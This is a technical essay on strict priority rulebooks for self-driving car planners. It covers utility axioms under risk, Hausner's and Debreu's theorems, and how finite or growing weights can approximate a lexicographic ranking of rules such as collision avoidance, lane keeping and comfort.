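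Smith (2025) explains in *How to Model Lexical Priority* that an infinite penalty creates a different problem, because minus infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still minus infinity. Suppose a doctor has to choose between three drugs, with a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-100-million risk of a fatal reaction. If death has infinite disutility, all three have the same expected utility, and the doctor may choose any of them. Likewise, a planner with an infinite penalty for collisions would have no reason to prefer holding speed to slowing gently, although slowing makes a collision ten times as likely.

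Comparing expected violations avoids this, because the planner trades off risks within the collision rule. For example, no collision, an impact at 1 m/s and an impact at 15 m/s score 0, 1 and 225, so the planner ranks a certain impact at 1 m/s equally with a 1-in-225 chance of an impact at 15 m/s. Continuity holds for these outcomes and fails only where the planner would have to trade a violation of one rule against a violation of another.

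The designer therefore has to choose the scale of each score more carefully when outcomes are uncertain. Impact speed and its square rank known impacts identically, but they can rank uncertain ones differently. If the score were the speed instead of its square, the tie would come at 1 in 15 rather than 1 in 225.

### Why independence survives

If the designer ranks every rule, each lottery has a list of expected violations, and the planner compares these lists from the top. Any two lists are comparable and the comparison is transitive, so the planner satisfies completeness and transitivity. For independence, take any rule r and mix lotteries A and B with the same lottery C. Writing E[r(A)] for the expected violation of r under A, the difference between the mixtures is

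E[r(pA + (1−p)C)] − E[r(pB + (1−p)C)] = p(E[r(A)] − E[r(B)]).

Mixing multiplies the difference on every rule by the same positive number p. No difference changes sign or shrinks to zero, so the same rule decides the comparison in the same direction. For example, if a stone has a 5% chance of cracking the windscreen whatever the car does, the gap in expected collision score between holding speed and braking falls from 0.225 to 0.21375, but braking still ranks higher.

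The argument also applies to rulebooks that leave some rules unranked against each other, because they order options using only the signs of these differences. The pedestrian rulebook, which does not rank flow against comfort, violates completeness as well as continuity but satisfies independence. The argument depends on using expected values, since quantiles and tail averages can violate independence too.

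### The Safety First axiom

Shakerinava and colleagues turn the refusal to accept any risk into an axiom of its own, which they call Safety First. It concerns an outcome X that is critically unsafe, and every outcome that does not tie with X counts as safe. The axiom holds if, for all lotteries A and B that involve only safe outcomes, and for every ε above 0,

εX + (1−ε)A ≺ B.

A lottery with any chance of X, however small, ranks below every lottery with none. For example, a day parked in a lay-by, if it carried no chance of X, would rank above an otherwise perfect journey with a one-in-a-trillion chance of X.

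The researchers assume that continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, and that the other three axioms hold throughout. They prove that the ranking then has a utility made of two numbers. A safe outcome o has utility (0, u(o)), where u is an ordinary utility function, and the unsafe outcome X has utility (−1, 0). Averaging over a lottery gives a first entry equal to the probability of safety minus 1, so the agent picks the lottery with the highest probability of safety. It uses expected reward to choose between lotteries that are equally safe. In their illustration, an agent moves between states, and leaving some of them carries a 10% chance of disaster. The agent gives up a large reward for a safer route from one state, but goes for the reward from another state where the routes are equally safe.

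This utility treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad, so it is cruder than using expected violations. For example, slowing down might raise the chance of hitting a pedestrian from 0.1% to 1% but cut the impact speed from 15 m/s to 2 m/s. The expected squared impact speed would fall from 0.225 to 0.04, so a planner that minimizes it would slow down. A planner with the two-number utility would hold its speed because that makes a collision less likely.

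Strictly ranked objectives also appear outside driving. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, describe the economist John Chipman's example of an investor who first minimises the probability of bankruptcy and then maximises expected wealth. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes a two-layer utility for the shutdown problem, which is how to design a useful AI system that still lets people switch it off.

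### Hausner's theorem

Melvin Hausner's theorem of 1954 shows that lists of utilities are what remains, in general, when continuity goes. With finitely many outcomes, a ranking of lotteries satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if there are utility functions u₁, …, u_K such that

A ≽ B if and only if (EU₁(A), …, EU_K(A)) ≥ (EU₁(B), …, EU_K(B)),

where EU₁(A) is the expected value of u₁ under A, and the first entry that differs decides which list is greater. If continuity holds as well, one entry is enough, and the result is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Blume and colleagues add that a ranking over n outcomes never needs more than n − 1 entries.

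They sketch a geometric proof, which is easiest to follow with three outcomes. Each lottery over uneventful driving, hard braking and a collision is a point in a triangle. By independence, a move in a given direction improves either every lottery in the triangle or none. A line therefore separates the directions that improve a lottery from those that make it worse. For the strict planner, the probability of collision is constant along this line, which gives the first utility. Moves along the line leave the first utility unchanged, so applying the same argument to the line gives a second utility, which favours less braking. Each round removes at least one dimension, so with n outcomes the process ends after at most n − 1 rounds. With infinitely many outcomes, the list of utilities may have to be infinitely long unless the ranking satisfies a further axiom.

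The planner's choices do not fully determine the numbers in the lower entries. Suppose that uneventful driving has utility (0, 0), hard braking (0, −1) and a collision (−1, 0), where the second entry measures comfort. Changing the collision's utility to (−1, 500) leaves every preference the same, because the second entry matters only between lotteries with the same probability of collision, and the change adds the same amount to the expected second entry of both. The comfort value of a collision therefore cannot be inferred from the planner's choices.

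According to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025), von Neumann and Morgenstern briefly considered lexicographic utility in 1947, and Hausner's theorem built on work he published with a co-author in 1952.

### How the lower rules fall idle

When outcomes are known, many candidate trajectories involve no collision, so they tie on the top rule and the planner uses the lower rules to choose between them. Under risk, most of those ties disappear, because every trajectory on a public road has some chance of ending in a collision and two trajectories almost never have exactly the same chance. Scoring collisions as yes or no doesn't restore the ties, because the probability of a collision still varies continuously. If one trajectory has a collision risk of 3.11 in a million and another has a risk of 3.12 in a million, a planner with strict priorities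 chooses the first, even if that means crossing a solid line and braking hard.

Moral philosophers have the same difficulty with absolute prohibitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* asks how someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person should evaluate an action with a tiny risk of doing so. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that every answer is bad. Refusing any positive risk is absurdly demanding, because a court that would not risk punishing an innocent person could never convict anyone. Applying the prohibition only when the violation is certain makes it pointless, because almost nothing is certain. Setting a risk threshold between these extremes leads to paradoxes when small risks add up.

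A planner that compares expected violations and accepts no risk can be criticized as too demanding, but part of Huemer's objection does not apply to it. He worries that an absolute prohibition could make every action wrong. The planner ranks its options instead of prohibiting them, so at least one option is always unbeaten. Its problem is that the lower rules hardly ever affect which option that is.

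Smith describes someone who could take a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache, with a one-in-100-million chance of causing a fatal accident. If avoiding deaths has strict priority over avoiding headaches, and nothing else is at stake, the driver has to stay at home, however many headaches the trip would relieve. A self-driving car that applied this reasoning to whole journeys would rarely set off. Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that strict priorities can still give satisfactory guidance, and Smith credits him with the idea of ignoring risks below some very low level. But ignoring those risks changes the ranking, and doing so means accepting that the unmodified version is too strict.

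*VNM expected utility theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an agent with Hausner's kind of utility would use the second entry only when it could not tell its options apart on the first, and would otherwise keep thinking. Since the first entry behaves almost exactly like an ordinary utility, the post concludes that dropping continuity makes little practical difference. This is a problem for the designer of a planner, because if ties on collision never occur, the planner acts like an expected-utility maximiser whose utility depends only on collisions, and the other rules have no effect.

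In practice some ties come back, but only because the planner's risk estimates are too imprecise to detect small differences. Suppose it simulates random futures and counts the collisions, and the true risk of holding speed is 1 in 1,000. With 100 simulated futures, it finds no collision about 90% of the time, so it treats holding speed as no riskier than braking and holds speed. With 10,000, it almost always finds a collision and brakes. A car with a computer fast enough to run that many simulations would therefore brake for nearly everyone on the pavement.

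The pedestrian example also leaves out the risk that braking creates, because its collision rule counts only pedestrians. Suppose braking to a stop carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of being hit from behind at 5 m/s. If one rule covers both kinds of collision, braking has an expected score of 25 × 0.0001 = 0.0025. Braking then beats holding speed only if the chance of someone stepping out is above about 1 in 90,000. This weighs the two collision risks sensibly against each other, but comfort and traffic flow still carry no weight.

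The outcome is much worse if the two kinds of collision have separate rules. Wongpiromsarn takes the example's rules from Helou and colleagues, who rank collisions with pedestrians strictly above collisions with vehicles. Applied to expected violations, that order makes a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting a pedestrian outweigh a certain rear-end crash. This is the hardest consequence of strict priority to defend, since people in cars die in crashes too. Merging the two rules avoids this consequence, but the designer then has to decide how many vehicle collisions are as bad as one collision with a pedestrian.

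### Whether continuity is a reasonable demand

These drawbacks count against strict priority in a planner, but they do not show that a rational agent must satisfy continuity, and there are good reasons to doubt that it must. Blume and colleagues report the criticism that theorists adopted the axiom more for mathematical convenience than because it describes how people behave. The axiom also has strange implications. According to the LessWrong post, on the harshest reading, anyone who prefers green socks to red ones must accept some small chance of losing immortality to get the green pair. Stefánsson compares a fantastic future for humanity with the same future plus one extra minute of happy life for one person. Continuity implies that some risk of extinction is worth accepting for the extra minute. Nick Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe forbids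 such trades, and so violates continuity in the same way as the planner.

Defenders of the axiom reply that a small enough risk, say one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, may well be worth taking for a small gain. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, answer that this does not make it unreasonable to refuse. A more challenging reply, in their view, is that someone who repeatedly refuses tiny risks may give up an enormous total gain, although the combined risk would still have been very small. They answer that a single refusal can be reasonable even if a general policy of refusing would not be.

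That answer may work for a person facing one choice, but it doesn't work for a planner, which is a general policy that every car in a fleet applies many times a day. Suppose the car spends ten seconds in some common situation avoiding a one-in-a-billion risk of a collision. A billion such delays add up to about 317 years of waiting and prevent one collision on average. Some people would accept that much waiting if the collision were fatal. If the risk is one in a trillion, strict priority still requires the planner to accept the delay each time, which adds up to about 317,000 years of waiting for each collision prevented.

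Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also examine the philosopher Larry Temkin's argument that continuity in harmless cases leads to continuity in extreme ones. A sequence of driving outcomes might begin with a smooth trip, continue through harder braking and closer stops to a touch at 0.01 m/s, and end in a fatal crash, with each outcome only slightly worse than the one before. It seems plausible that a large enough chance of moving one step up can always make up for a risk of moving one step down.

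If a to e are five neighbouring outcomes in such a sequence, from best to worst, then on this assumption b is as good as some lottery between a and c, c is as good as one between b and d, and d is as good as one between c and e. We can replace d with its lottery inside the lottery for c, and then replace c with the result inside the lottery for b. This gives a lottery that is as good as b and can end in e. If each of the original lotteries had a 90% chance of the better outcome, the chance of e is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The same steps work for a sequence of any length, so a nearly perfect trip is as good as a lottery with some chance of a fatal crash. Temkin's version of the proof assumed expected utility theory, which already includes continuity. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz repaired it by using only transitivity and the principle that replacing a prize with an equally good one leaves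 the lottery equally good.

A strict planner satisfies both of those principles, so it has to reject one of the small steps. It rejects the step from stopping just short of an obstacle to touching it at 0.01 m/s. Passengers might not notice the difference, but the planner won't accept any risk of the touch, however large the gain in comfort. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suspect that the assumption about small steps is at fault, because it leads to the same kind of paradox as the claim that removing one grain never stops a heap of sand from being a heap. Their suspicion gives the planner's designer some support for having a break in the ranking, but not for putting it at first contact. A break between damage to property and injury to people would be easier to defend, although the outcomes on either side of it would still be nearly identical.

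Stefánsson explores a compromise in which an agent accepts some risk of catastrophe for a large enough gain but never for a small one. In a toy example with ten ranked outcomes, of which only the worst is catastrophic, the agent will risk catastrophe to move from the third-worst outcome to the best, but not from the second-best to the best. A car with such preferences might risk a collision to get a passenger having a heart attack to hospital, but not to give a smoother ride, whereas strict priority rules out both risks. Stefánsson considers it too extreme to hold that no improvement, however large, could justify any risk of catastrophe.

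A planner cannot adopt this compromise if it keeps independence and trades off safe outcomes in the ordinary way. Suppose that it accepts a one-in-a-million risk of collision in order to reach the hospital in time, and that it values a smoother ride as much as a one-in-a-thousand chance of that gain. Independence then implies that it should accept a collision risk of about one in a billion for the smoother ride. If one gain can justify some risk of collision, then every gain can, and continuity holds again. Stefánsson avoids this result by rejecting independence. A designer who wants to keep independence must have the planner either refuse every such risk or assign collisions a finite penalty.

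## Replacing the ranking with a weighted score when outcomes are known

A designer who gives collisions a finite penalty has to decide how large to make it. The weights on the rules should at least lead to the same trajectory as the strict ranking when the planner knows what will happen. If they do, the planner can minimise a single weighted score instead of solving a separate optimisation problem for each rule, which saves a lot of computation.

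When there are finitely many outcomes, some set of weights always reproduces the strict ranking. Suppose there are two rules. The smallest gap between unequal scores on the top rule is 0.1, and the largest gap on the lower rule is 5. If the lower rule has a weight of 1, any weight above 50 on the top rule works, because the smallest gain on the top rule then outweighs the largest loss on the lower one. With more rules, the designer can set the weights one at a time, starting with the lowest rule.

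However, many scores have no smallest gap between values. In the first stopped-car example, raising the weight on impact speed only lowered the speed at which the planner made the wrong choice. An impact can always be slower, so every finite weight gives the wrong choice at some low enough speed.

### Yes/no rules

Rules that a trajectory either keeps or breaks avoid this difficulty, because every gap is 1. With N such rules there are only 2^N combinations of kept and broken rules, each with its own rank. With three rules there are eight ranks, and a trajectory that keeps only the top rule comes fourth, one place above a trajectory that keeps only the other two.

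Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner on this fact at the chip company NVIDIA. As in the later work of Halder and colleagues, each rule has a robustness, which is negative when the trajectory breaks the rule. The planner maximises the reward

R(ρ) = Σ [a^(N−i+1) · step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/N], with a > 2,

where the sum runs from the most important rule, i = 1, to the least important, i = N. The robustness ρᵢ lies between −a/2 and a/2, and step(ρᵢ) is 1 if ρᵢ is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The first term is a bonus for keeping the rule, and it grows exponentially with the rule's importance. The second terms add up to the average robustness, which separates trajectories that keep exactly the same rules.

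The proof starts with rule k, the most important rule that one trajectory keeps and the other breaks. Keeping it earns a^(N−k+1). The other trajectory can earn at most a + a² + … + a^(N−k) from the lower-ranked rules. When a is greater than 2, this total falls short of a^(N−k+1) by more than a. Average robustness can differ by at most a between two trajectories, so it can't close the gap.

Veer and colleagues set a to 2.01 in their tests, so with three rules the bonuses are 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01. The two lower bonuses total 6.05, which is 2.07 less than the top one. That margin is slightly more than the 2.01 that robustness could make up. If a were exactly 2, the margin and the amount robustness could make up would both be 2, and a trajectory that broke the top rule could tie with one that kept it. Halder and colleagues' packed score extends this idea from two levels per rule to many.

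A step function is flat except where it jumps, so it gives no guidance to an optimiser that follows slopes. Veer and colleagues therefore replaced step(ρᵢ) with sigmoid(cρᵢ), a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and becomes steeper as c grows. The proof does not cover this version, and close to the boundary of a rule the smooth reward can rank trajectories in the wrong order. With two rules and c = 30, the value in one of their illustrations, a trajectory that satisfies the top rule by 0.01 and breaks the lower rule by 0.5 has a reward of 2.08. One that breaks the top rule by 0.01 and satisfies the lower rule by 0.5 has a reward of 3.97, so the planner prefers the trajectory that breaks the top rule. A larger c narrows the range in which this happens but makes the reward harder to optimise.

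The reward also has many local maxima, where a slope-following search can get stuck, so the planner worked in two stages. It first built 7,776 candidate trajectories from six combinations of acceleration and steering, then improved the one with the highest reward using ten steps of a slope-following optimiser. The researchers tested it in six simulated scenarios, with six rules on the open road and seven at junctions. In one, the car approached a stationary vehicle too fast to stop, and it moved into the next lane. It passed on the shoulder when traffic blocked that lane, and stopped when it was travelling slowly enough to do so. On a desktop computer, average planning times ranged from 0.091 to 0.105 seconds, with a maximum of 0.133 seconds.

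That was fast for 2022, and the researchers believed theirs was the first planner to follow a rule hierarchy in real time. But they assumed that the future motion of every other vehicle was known, and they left uncertainty to future work.

A more basic limitation is that the bonuses do not depend on how badly a trajectory breaks a rule. Penlington, Zanardi and Frazzoli (2024), in *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of a car that has just finished overtaking and is still in the oncoming lane, with nothing in its way. Its rules rank driving in the correct lane above staying in the centre of a lane, so it should move back. With the reward of Veer and colleagues, it drives straight on. Every available trajectory starts in the wrong lane and so breaks the higher rule, and one that breaks it only briefly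 gets no bonus for doing so. Moving back also breaks the lower rule, because it takes the car off the centre of its lane.

Average robustness doesn't solve this, because it gives every rule the same influence. If two trajectories break the same two rules, with robustness of (−0.1, −0.9) and (−0.2, −0.1), strict priority on graded scores ranks the first higher, but the reward ranks the second higher because its average is higher. The theorem still holds, since it guarantees the right order only between trajectories that satisfy different sets of rules. But a designer who cares about the size of a violation needs graded rules, which again have the problem of the smallest gap.

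### Why graded rules have no exact score

In 1954, the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no real-valued function can represent the strict order on pairs of real numbers. No formula that turns two violation scores into one number can therefore reproduce this order, whether it uses weighted sums, logarithms, powers or anything else. *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences* (Banerjee, 2018) generalises the argument.

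Suppose that each of two rules can have any score from zero upwards, and that some function u ranks outcomes exactly as strict priority does. For every possible score r on the top rule, an outcome with scores (r, 0) is better than one with scores (r, 1), so there must be a gap between the numbers u gives them. The gaps for different values of r can't overlap, because an outcome with a lower score on the top rule beats every outcome with a higher score on that rule.

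Every gap on the number line contains at least one fraction, and gaps that don't overlap contain different fractions, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as values of r. But the fractions can all be listed one after another, which is impossible for the real numbers. The function u therefore cannot exist.

Debreu's argument doesn't involve probability, so this failure is separate from the failure of continuity in the previous section. It needs uncountably many outcomes, whereas continuity can fail with only three. If the outcomes can be listed, an ordinal utility always exists: give the nth outcome on the list a value of 1/2ⁿ, and let each outcome's utility be the sum of the values of the outcomes ranked below it. This function reproduces the order, but it is not a weighted sum of violations, and a sum with finite weights may still fail to reproduce the order.

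| Possible scores on each of two rules | Ordinal utility for the whole ranking? | Finite weights for the whole ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many levels | Yes | Yes |
| All fractions from 0 to 1 | Yes | No |
| All real numbers from 0 to 1 | No | No |

In the middle row, no weighted score can reproduce the ranking. An outcome that scores 0 on the top rule and 1 on the lower rule must rank above outcomes that score 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on for the top rule and 0 on the lower. Each of these comparisons needs a larger weight on the top rule than the one before, so no finite weight satisfies them all.

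Penlington and colleagues argue that Debreu's result has no practical effect because computers have limited numerical precision. They are right that a computer can distinguish only finitely many scores, so a suitable function always exists, but its values may not fit in a standard 64-bit number. With six rules, each with a million possible scores, an exact packed score would need 10³⁶ different values, while a 64-bit number can take only about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A planner that rounds the packed score loses the digits that hold the scores for the least important rules.

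Another option is to allow scores that are not real numbers. For the strict order on the plane, Rizza constructs utility functions whose values violate the Archimedean property. A designer could then multiply the lower rule's score by an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number. Some researchers have built optimisation methods on this idea, but according to Penlington and colleagues, these methods so far handle only linear and mixed-integer problems, and planning a car's motion does not fit either type.

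### Finding only the best option

A planner follows one trajectory at a time, so it only has to identify the top-ranked one. This is much easier than getting the whole ranking right.

Let x be the car's sideways distance in metres from the centre of its lane, with positive values to the left. The top rule is to stay in the centre. The lower rule is to leave room for a cyclist on the right, and its violation score is (x−1)², which is zero when the car is one metre left of centre. Strict priority puts the car exactly in the centre, at x = 0.

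A designer who scores the top rule as x² and gives it a weight of w has the planner minimise

w·x² + (x−1)².

The minimum is at x = 1/(1+w), which is not 0 for any finite w. If the designer uses |x| instead, the planner minimises w·|x| + (x−1)², which has its minimum at x = 1 − w/2 when w is below 2 and at exactly 0 when w is 2 or more.

| Weight on the top rule | Offset with x² | Offset with the absolute value of x |
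|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 2 | 0.33 m | 0 m |
| 10 | 0.09 m | 0 m |
| 100 | 0.01 m | 0 m |

The difference comes from the slopes at the centre. As the car starts to move left, the lower rule's score falls at a rate of 2 per metre. The slope of w·x² is zero at the centre whatever the weight, so a small enough move to the left always lowers the total. The slope of w·|x| is w right up to the centre, so with a weight of 2 or more, no move lowers the total. Optimisation researchers call a penalty exact if some finite weight gives the true constrained optimum, as the absolute value does here.

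Under strict priority, x² and |x| are interchangeable because they put all offsets in the same order, but they can lead to different choices under a weighted score. This matters particularly for the collision rule. The kinetic-energy score that Censi and colleagues suggest for collisions with people grows with the square of speed. Suppose a planner adds this score to the others with a finite weight, and slightly gentler braking improves a lower-ranked rule's score at a steady rate. The planner will then choose an impact at some very low speed over no impact. Scoring the impact speed itself can avoid this if the weight is large enough.

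A weighted score with a weight of 2 finds the best offset but doesn't reproduce the ranking of the others. Strict priority ranks 0.1 metres to the right above 0.2 metres to the left, because the first is closer to the centre. The weighted score reverses this order, giving 1.41 to the first and 1.04 to the second, where lower is better. A larger weight would correct this pair, but no weight corrects every pair. For every distance r > 0, the offsets r and −r tie on the top rule and differ on the lower one, so by Debreu's argument no ordinal utility function can represent the ranking.

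Operations researchers worked on this problem decades before anyone applied it to cars. According to *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026), Sherali proved in *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs* (1982) that finite weights exist for linear programs, in which every objective and constraint is linear. Such weights exist because the feasible options form a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, and some corner is always optimal. The planner is in effect choosing from a finite list, for which suitable weights always exist.

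*Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (Sherali and Soyster, 1983) gives counterexamples in which no finite weights recover the strict optimum. A curved trade-off can have this effect. Suppose that accepting a violation of v on the top rule reduces the violation of the lower rule by √v. A violation of 0.01 then gives a reduction of 0.1, which is 10 times as large, and a violation of 0.0001 gives a reduction of 0.01, which is 100 times as large. This ratio grows without limit as v shrinks, so for any finite weight, some small violation is worth accepting. The squared penalty creates this kind of curve, because a violation score of v = x² allows an offset of √v. A designer can therefore produce a counterexample unintentionally by choosing a smooth penalty.

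### Weights that are valid for a single decision

Even with an exact penalty, the weight the planner needs depends on the situation. The threshold of 2 in the cyclist example is the rate at which the lower rule pulls the car off centre. If the lower rule pulled ten times as hard, the threshold would be 20. A designer who fixes the weights in advance has to guess the strongest pull the car will encounter.

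The usual approach is to set the weights far apart, for instance in the ratio 100:10:1. In August 2026, Hajieghrary and colleagues at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics published an alternative that calculates which weights reproduce the strict optimum of a given problem. The theory covers convex problems, roughly those in which blending two feasible trajectories gives another feasible trajectory that scores no worse than the same blend of their scores.

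Each trajectory can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its violation scores and its performance cost, which the planner minimises once all the rules are settled. These points, together with every point at least as bad as one of them on all coordinates, form a convex region with the strict optimum on its edge. Minimising a weighted sum is like sliding a plane towards the region until it touches, with the weights setting the plane's tilt. The weights are right exactly when the plane can touch the region at the strict optimum without cutting through it.

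One of their examples has two quantities, z₁ and z₂, each between 0 and 10. The top rule is that z₁ + z₂ must not exceed 8, the second is that z₁ must not exceed 3, and the performance cost is −2z₁ − z₂, so larger values are better. Strict priority gives z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 5. If each penalty is a hinge, which is zero while the rule holds and then rises in proportion to the excess, all weights of 1 or more reproduce this solution. The two weights can be equal, or the lower rule can have the larger one, as long as each weight is large enough that the penalty for breaking its rule at least offsets the resulting reduction in performance cost.

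For problems with hinge penalties and linear constraints, the valid weights form a region with flat sides, and a linear program can find a point well inside it. Hajieghrary and colleagues call the result a certificate. They also prove that squared hinges have no valid finite weights when breaking a rule that is exactly at its limit would improve a lower-priority term, because the violation then shrinks only in proportion to 1/w, as in the cyclist example.

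They tested the method in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded drives. Safety rules ranked first, then legal rules, then comfort rules, and last a performance cost for keeping to the desired speed. They obtained certificates for 11 of the 14 scenario types they examined. In nine of these, the weights were in a ratio of 1:1:1 or about 2:1:1. In the other two, the safety weight was 168 and 1,503 times the others.

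These ratios show that wide separation is often unnecessary, but not that equal weights are especially good. In three of the nine cases, the method returned the midpoint of the permitted range because a very wide range of weights would have worked. The more useful finding is that, of the conventional weights of 1,000, 100 and 10, the comfort weight of 10 was too low in two types of scenario, where it had to be at least about 89 to outweigh the performance cost. Designers who worry only about the ratio between safety and comfort can easily miss this error because it is at the bottom of the ranking.

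In one episode captured at every 0.1-second planning step, 83 of the 144 usable steps yielded certificates, but the median certificate was no longer valid at the next step, and none lasted longer than 0.3 seconds. The set of rules exactly at their limits changed at nearly every step, and the valid weights changed with it. In the wider study, which sampled 14 types of scenario every 2.5 seconds, no type had a single set of weights that worked at every sampled moment.

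The planner must solve for the rules in order of priority before it can issue a certificate, which undermines the main reason for using weights. Once it has that solution, it no longer needs the weights for that decision, so they are useful only if it reuses them later, when they may be wrong. Hajieghrary and colleagues therefore tried a compromise in which the planner used stored weights until the pattern of kept and broken rules changed, and then solved for the rules in order. This check caught only 55% of the cases in which the weights had become invalid. The median computing time per step was 1.14 seconds with weights alone, 6.10 seconds with the compromise and 10.85 seconds when solving for the rules in order. All three are far too slow for the 0.1 seconds available, although the software was an unoptimised prototype.

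Certified weights brought the car's behaviour closer to the strict planner's. Among episodes in which the weighted planner broke a traffic law, the share that matched an episode under the strict planner rose from 23% with conventional weights to 46% with certified ones.

Less expectedly, the compromise beat the strict planner in nine of 11 scenarios and lost in one when whole drives were judged by the strict ranking, with small tolerances. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because it narrowly missed their corrected threshold for statistical significance. It is still plausible, because a planner that finds the strict optimum every 0.1 seconds may avoid a tiny violation now and cause a larger one later. Matching the strict choice at each step therefore does not guarantee the best drive.

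### Weights that change during the search

Another response to the lack of a universal weight is to let the weights grow while the planner searches. Penlington and colleagues take this approach. With N rules numbered from 0 for the most important, their planner minimises

λᴺ·r₀(x) + λᴺ⁻¹·r₁(x) + … + λ·r_(N−1)(x)

and increases λ as it goes. Each rule's weight is 1/λ times the weight of the rule above it, and this ratio falls towards zero as λ grows. Any sequence of weights, with one set for each step k, has the same effect if the ratio of every weight to the next higher one goes to zero.

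For any two outcomes that strict priority ranks differently, the weighted score ranks them correctly after some step k₀, which depends on the pair. Suppose there are two rules, and at step k the top rule has k times the weight of the lower one. An outcome that scores 0 on the top rule and 1 on the lower should beat one that scores 0.01 and 0, and it does once k passes 100. If the second outcome scores 0.0001 on the top rule instead, the order is right only once k passes 10,000.

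No finite step gives weights that rank every pair of outcomes correctly. At any step k, an outcome that scores 1/(2k) on the top rule and 0 on the lower has a weighted score of 0.5, so it wrongly beats the outcome that scores 0 and 1. Debreu's result implies the same, because weights that worked for every pair would give a real-valued representation of the strict order, which the result rules out. The planner always stops after finitely many steps, so its final weights would always misrank some outcomes.

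Penlington and colleagues instead require the ratio of the better outcome's score to the worse one's to approach a limit below 1, but this test fails in some cases. Consider two outcomes with violations of (1, 1) and (1, 2), whose scores are λ² + λ and λ² + 2λ. The first outcome is better, and its score is lower for every positive λ. But the ratio approaches 1 as λ grows, because the λ² term from the shared violation of the top rule dominates both scores. A guarantee in terms of a step k₀ for each pair avoids this problem.

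The researchers also assume that every rule's score is smooth and has zero slope exactly where a trajectory satisfies the rule. This property makes the squared penalty in the cyclist example inexact. If a lower rule conflicts with such a rule, the planner breaks the higher rule slightly at every finite λ, and the violation disappears only as λ goes to infinity. The method therefore needs growing weights, whereas a designer who used hinges could in principle stop at a finite weight.

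The planner can solve the whole optimisation problem for each value of λ before moving to the next, or it can raise λ after every small step of a single search. The first method takes one full optimisation per value of λ, while solving the rules in order of priority takes one per rule. It therefore takes more computation when there are more values than rules, so Penlington and colleagues use it mainly to check the theory. The second method takes roughly as much computation as one long search, which can be less than solving the rules in order, but it is not guaranteed to reach the optimum for any particular λ.

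The researchers tested both methods in simulation on a jaywalker who steps onto the road and freezes. At 50 km/h the car could not stop in time, and both methods steered it around the pedestrian through the oncoming lane and back. At 18 km/h both stopped it in its own lane. The method that solves fully for each value of λ left the car closer to the pedestrian at both speeds, which the researchers expected because it satisfies the rules more fully. Clearance beyond a fixed safety distance does not improve compliance with the collision rule, and it can only worsen compliance with the lower-ranked rules. In the overtaking case where the reward of Veer and colleagues failed, both methods returned the car to the correct lane.

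However, the theory does not guarantee the strict optimum. It concerns only how far down the ranking the first broken rule comes, not how badly the car breaks that rule. Penlington and colleagues acknowledge that the faster method may not return the best trajectory among those with the same first broken rule.

They also leave numerical stability and convergence guarantees to future work. Stability matters because the weights can differ greatly in size. With five rules, as in these tests, and λ at 10,000, the top weight is 10¹⁶ times the bottom one. Standard 64-bit floating-point numbers hold only about 16 significant digits, so rounding can erase the least important rule's contribution when the top rule's score is well above zero.

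## Setting the weights when a collision is only probable

A planner uncertain about what will happen can average a weighted score over the possible outcomes, as CoPlanner does. Weights that reproduce the strict ranking of known outcomes may then fail badly, because averaging multiplies the collision penalty by the collision's probability, which is usually small, while the penalties for delay and discomfort are often certain and count in full.

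### A reward that accepts a 74% chance of a collision

The reward that Veer and colleagues designed shows how large the error can be. When the future is known, it always ranks a trajectory that avoids a collision above one that doesn't. They left uncertainty to future work, so the figures below, which are not theirs, come from taking the expected value of the reward without its small term for average robustness.

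With three rules and a set to 2.01, the bonuses are 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01. Suppose that one trajectory is certain to avoid a collision but breaks both of the other rules, so its reward is 8.12. Another trajectory keeps both of the other rules whatever happens, but collides with probability p. Its expected reward is

(1 − p) × 8.12 + 6.05,

which is higher than 8.12 whenever p is below 6.05/8.12, or about 74%. With six rules, the top bonus is 65.94 and the other five add up to 63.30, so the limit rises to about 96%.

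| What the riskier trajectory gains | Highest acceptable chance of a collision, three rules | Highest acceptable chance of a collision, six rules |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every lower rule | 74% | 96% |
| Keeps only the second rule | 50% | 50% |
| Keeps only the last rule | 25% | 3% |

These figures assume that a collision breaks no other rules. If it broke all of them, the limits in the top row would fall to 43% and 49%, which are still absurd. In the six-rule list that Veer and colleagues used on the open road, the fifth rule requires the car to go at least 2 m/s. A planner maximising the expected reward would accept a 6% chance of hitting a stationary car rather than break even this low-ranked rule.

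Increasing a lowers the limit in the top row, but only slowly. For N rules, the limit is (1 − a^(−(N−1)))/(a − 1), which is close to 1/(a − 1) when a is large. To lower the limit to one in a million, a must be about a million, and with six rules the top bonus is then about 10³⁶.

### How large the weight has to be

The weight needed depends on two quantities. Suppose the collision rule is yes/no, so that its expected score is the probability of a collision. Let D be the most by which two options can differ in their total weighted score on the lower rules, and let δ be the smallest difference between two unequal collision probabilities. If the collision rule has weight w, choosing the riskier option costs at least wδ and gains at most D. The collision rule therefore keeps its strict priority if

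w > D/δ.

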